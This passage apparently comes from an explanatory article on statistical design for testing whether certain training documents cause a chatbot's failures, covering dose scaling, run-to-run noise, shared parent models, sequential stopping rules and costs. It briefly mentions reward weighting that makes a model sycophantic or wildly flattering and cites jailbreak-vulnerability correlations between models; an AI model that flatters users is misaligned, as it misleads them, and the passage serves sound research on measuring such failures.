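If the effect were proportional to the share, scaling from the first row would give about 0.9 points in the second row and 0.1 in the third. The measured effects are larger, but the curve is very uncertain. The standard deviation across seeds in the second row was 4.5 points, so a 95% interval for the effect runs from about −8 to +14. The later parents differ in both dose and training time. As a check, Lu and colleagues kept the 49-billion-token parent and reduced the amount of added data. A tenth of the data still had a clear effect, but a hundredth had almost none.

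A higher dose can make results vary more between runs. Zhao and colleagues' runs, for example, split into two groups at an intermediate share of exam questions. A developer who chose a dose near such a split might need more runs than at the normal dose. Testing several doses, including one close to normal, makes extrapolation safer but adds back some of the runs that the higher dose was meant to eliminate.

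The dose can also be the weight given to a reward. If the developer suspects that rewarding a model for users' thumbs-up ratings makes it sycophantic, one arm can give those ratings several times their usual weight. But a very heavy weight may produce a different behavior, such as flattery so extreme that the model stops answering questions.

Another approach is to build a model that shows the failure often and test the intervention on it, as Africa and Mani did with deliberately flawed models. If the failure rate is 20%, 200 outputs per run contain as many failures as 40,000 outputs from the chatbot. But the minimum number of runs is still 10 unless c is smaller or the intervention has a larger effect on the flawed model. A failure that arose during ordinary training may also respond differently to the intervention than one the developer put there.

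### Using smaller models and earlier runs

Developers often have earlier runs that can show how much results vary. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the spread in one recipe's results across seeds, which they call the *noise floor*, was about twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report.

Pooling data across recipes gives a better estimate of the spread between runs. Three runs of each of ten earlier recipes provide 20 degrees of freedom for estimating a common c. A new experiment with three runs per arm adds four more, and using all 24 instead of only those four lowers the t-test's cutoff from 2.78 to 2.06. At c = 0.5, this raises the power to detect a halving from about 22% to 32%. Even perfect knowledge of c would raise it only to 34%, because the runs would still be just as noisy. A *hierarchical prior* is more flexible because it lets c differ between recipes.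 It assumes that the values come from one distribution, so the estimate for a recipe with few runs also uses data from the others.

The intervention may also change the spread, as it did for the image generators, so the developer should check the prior against a few runs of the new recipe.

Earlier runs of the unchanged recipe can also serve as the old arm. If the developer has 30 of them and samples 100,000 outputs from each, the formula requires only 3 new runs to detect a halving of the failure rate at c = 0.5. However, changes in software, hardware or data since the earlier runs could affect the comparison, a risk that training both arms together reduces.

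When no earlier runs exist, researchers can measure variation with less compute by training smaller models. Chang and colleagues found a similar pattern at 150 million, 300 million and a billion parameters. Post-trained copies of one pretraining run were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks, with correlations of 0.981 to 0.988, while correlations between separate pretraining runs were 0.770 to 0.814. This suggests that small models could be used to test whether a shared parent is worth using, though c may differ with size.

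Using a smaller or less-trained model to estimate the size of an effect is riskier than using it to estimate the amount of noise. The effect that Lu and colleagues measured was about 18 times as large at their earliest checkpoint as at their latest. A developer who used the early checkpoint as a proxy to save compute would have correctly found that the data could matter, but would have greatly overestimated its benefit for a fully trained model. Small models are more useful for choosing which interventions to test in a larger experiment than for estimating effect sizes.

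### Adding runs in stages

In a *sequential design*, the developer does some of the training runs, tests the result, and does more only if the evidence isn't yet strong enough. The cutoffs have to allow for repeated testing. With the usual cutoff of 1.96, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% with one check to about 8% with two and about 14% with five.

Medical statisticians have worked out cutoffs that keep the total false positive rate at 5%. One of the simplest methods, published by Stuart Pocock in 1977, uses the same higher cutoff at every check, which is 2.18 standard errors for two checks. In the original experiment, the developer could train 8 runs per arm, stop if the difference exceeds this cutoff, and otherwise train 8 more per arm. This gives almost 80% power. If the documents cause half of the failures, the experiment stops halfway about 46% of the time and uses an average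 of 12 runs per arm. If the documents are harmless, it almost always needs all 16. Stopping when a significant result has become unlikely would save runs in that case, but would reduce power somewhat.

These figures assume that c is known. With so few runs, the boundaries need a correction like the t-test's, which the developer can find by simulation. Stopping early also exaggerates the estimated effect. At the first check, the observed drop crosses the boundary only if it exceeds about 5.2 failures per 10,000, so every early stop overstates a true drop of 5. Training in stages also takes longer, which matters most when each run lasts weeks.

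### A combined design for the chatbot

Suppose the suspect documents are in the chatbot's post-training data, so both arms can start from one base model. The developer draws 100,000 outputs per run and wants to detect a halving of the failure rate at the normal dose. The next table uses c = 0.5 and the correlation of 0.63 calculated from Chang and colleagues' results.

| Design | Outputs per run | Runs per arm by formula | Runs per arm with a t-test |
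|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with separate base models | 10,000 | 15 | 16 |
| Separate base models, more outputs | 100,000 | 11 | 12 |
| A different shared parent for each pair | 100,000 | 6 | 8 |
| One shared parent for all runs | 100,000 | 5 | 6 |

Before training all 12 runs of the last design, the developer can test whether the documents have any effect at a high dose. This first stage has three runs without the documents and three with ten times the normal amount. If the rate rises from 5 to 55 failures per 10,000, as in the straight-line example, a t-test on the logarithms of the rates is almost certain to detect it. If the test finds no increase, the developer can stop after these six runs. That result wouldn't prove the documents harmless, because three runs per arm would miss a doubling of the rate about half the time.

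If the high dose does increase failures, the developer trains three more runs without the documents and six with the normal amount. The full experiment then has 15 runs instead of the original 30. At $10,000 per fine-tune and one cent per output, it costs $165,000 instead of $303,000. The high-dose runs show that the documents can cause the failure, and the developer uses the other 12 to measure how much removing the documents reduces it.

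The savings depend on ρ and c, which are both uncertain. If the base model and post-training contribute equally to the variance, ρ is 0.5 and the main comparison needs 7 runs per arm instead of 6. An error in c matters much more, because if c is 1, the formula requires 16 runs per arm even with a shared parent and 100,000 outputs per run. The first six runs don't give a precise estimate of the spread, but they do give an early warning if it is that large.

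A developer who wants the conclusion to cover other base models needs eight parent models, each post-trained once with the documents and once without. If the documents were in the pretraining data from the beginning, the two arms can't share a trained parent model, and better measurement alone reduces the number of runs only to 12 per arm.
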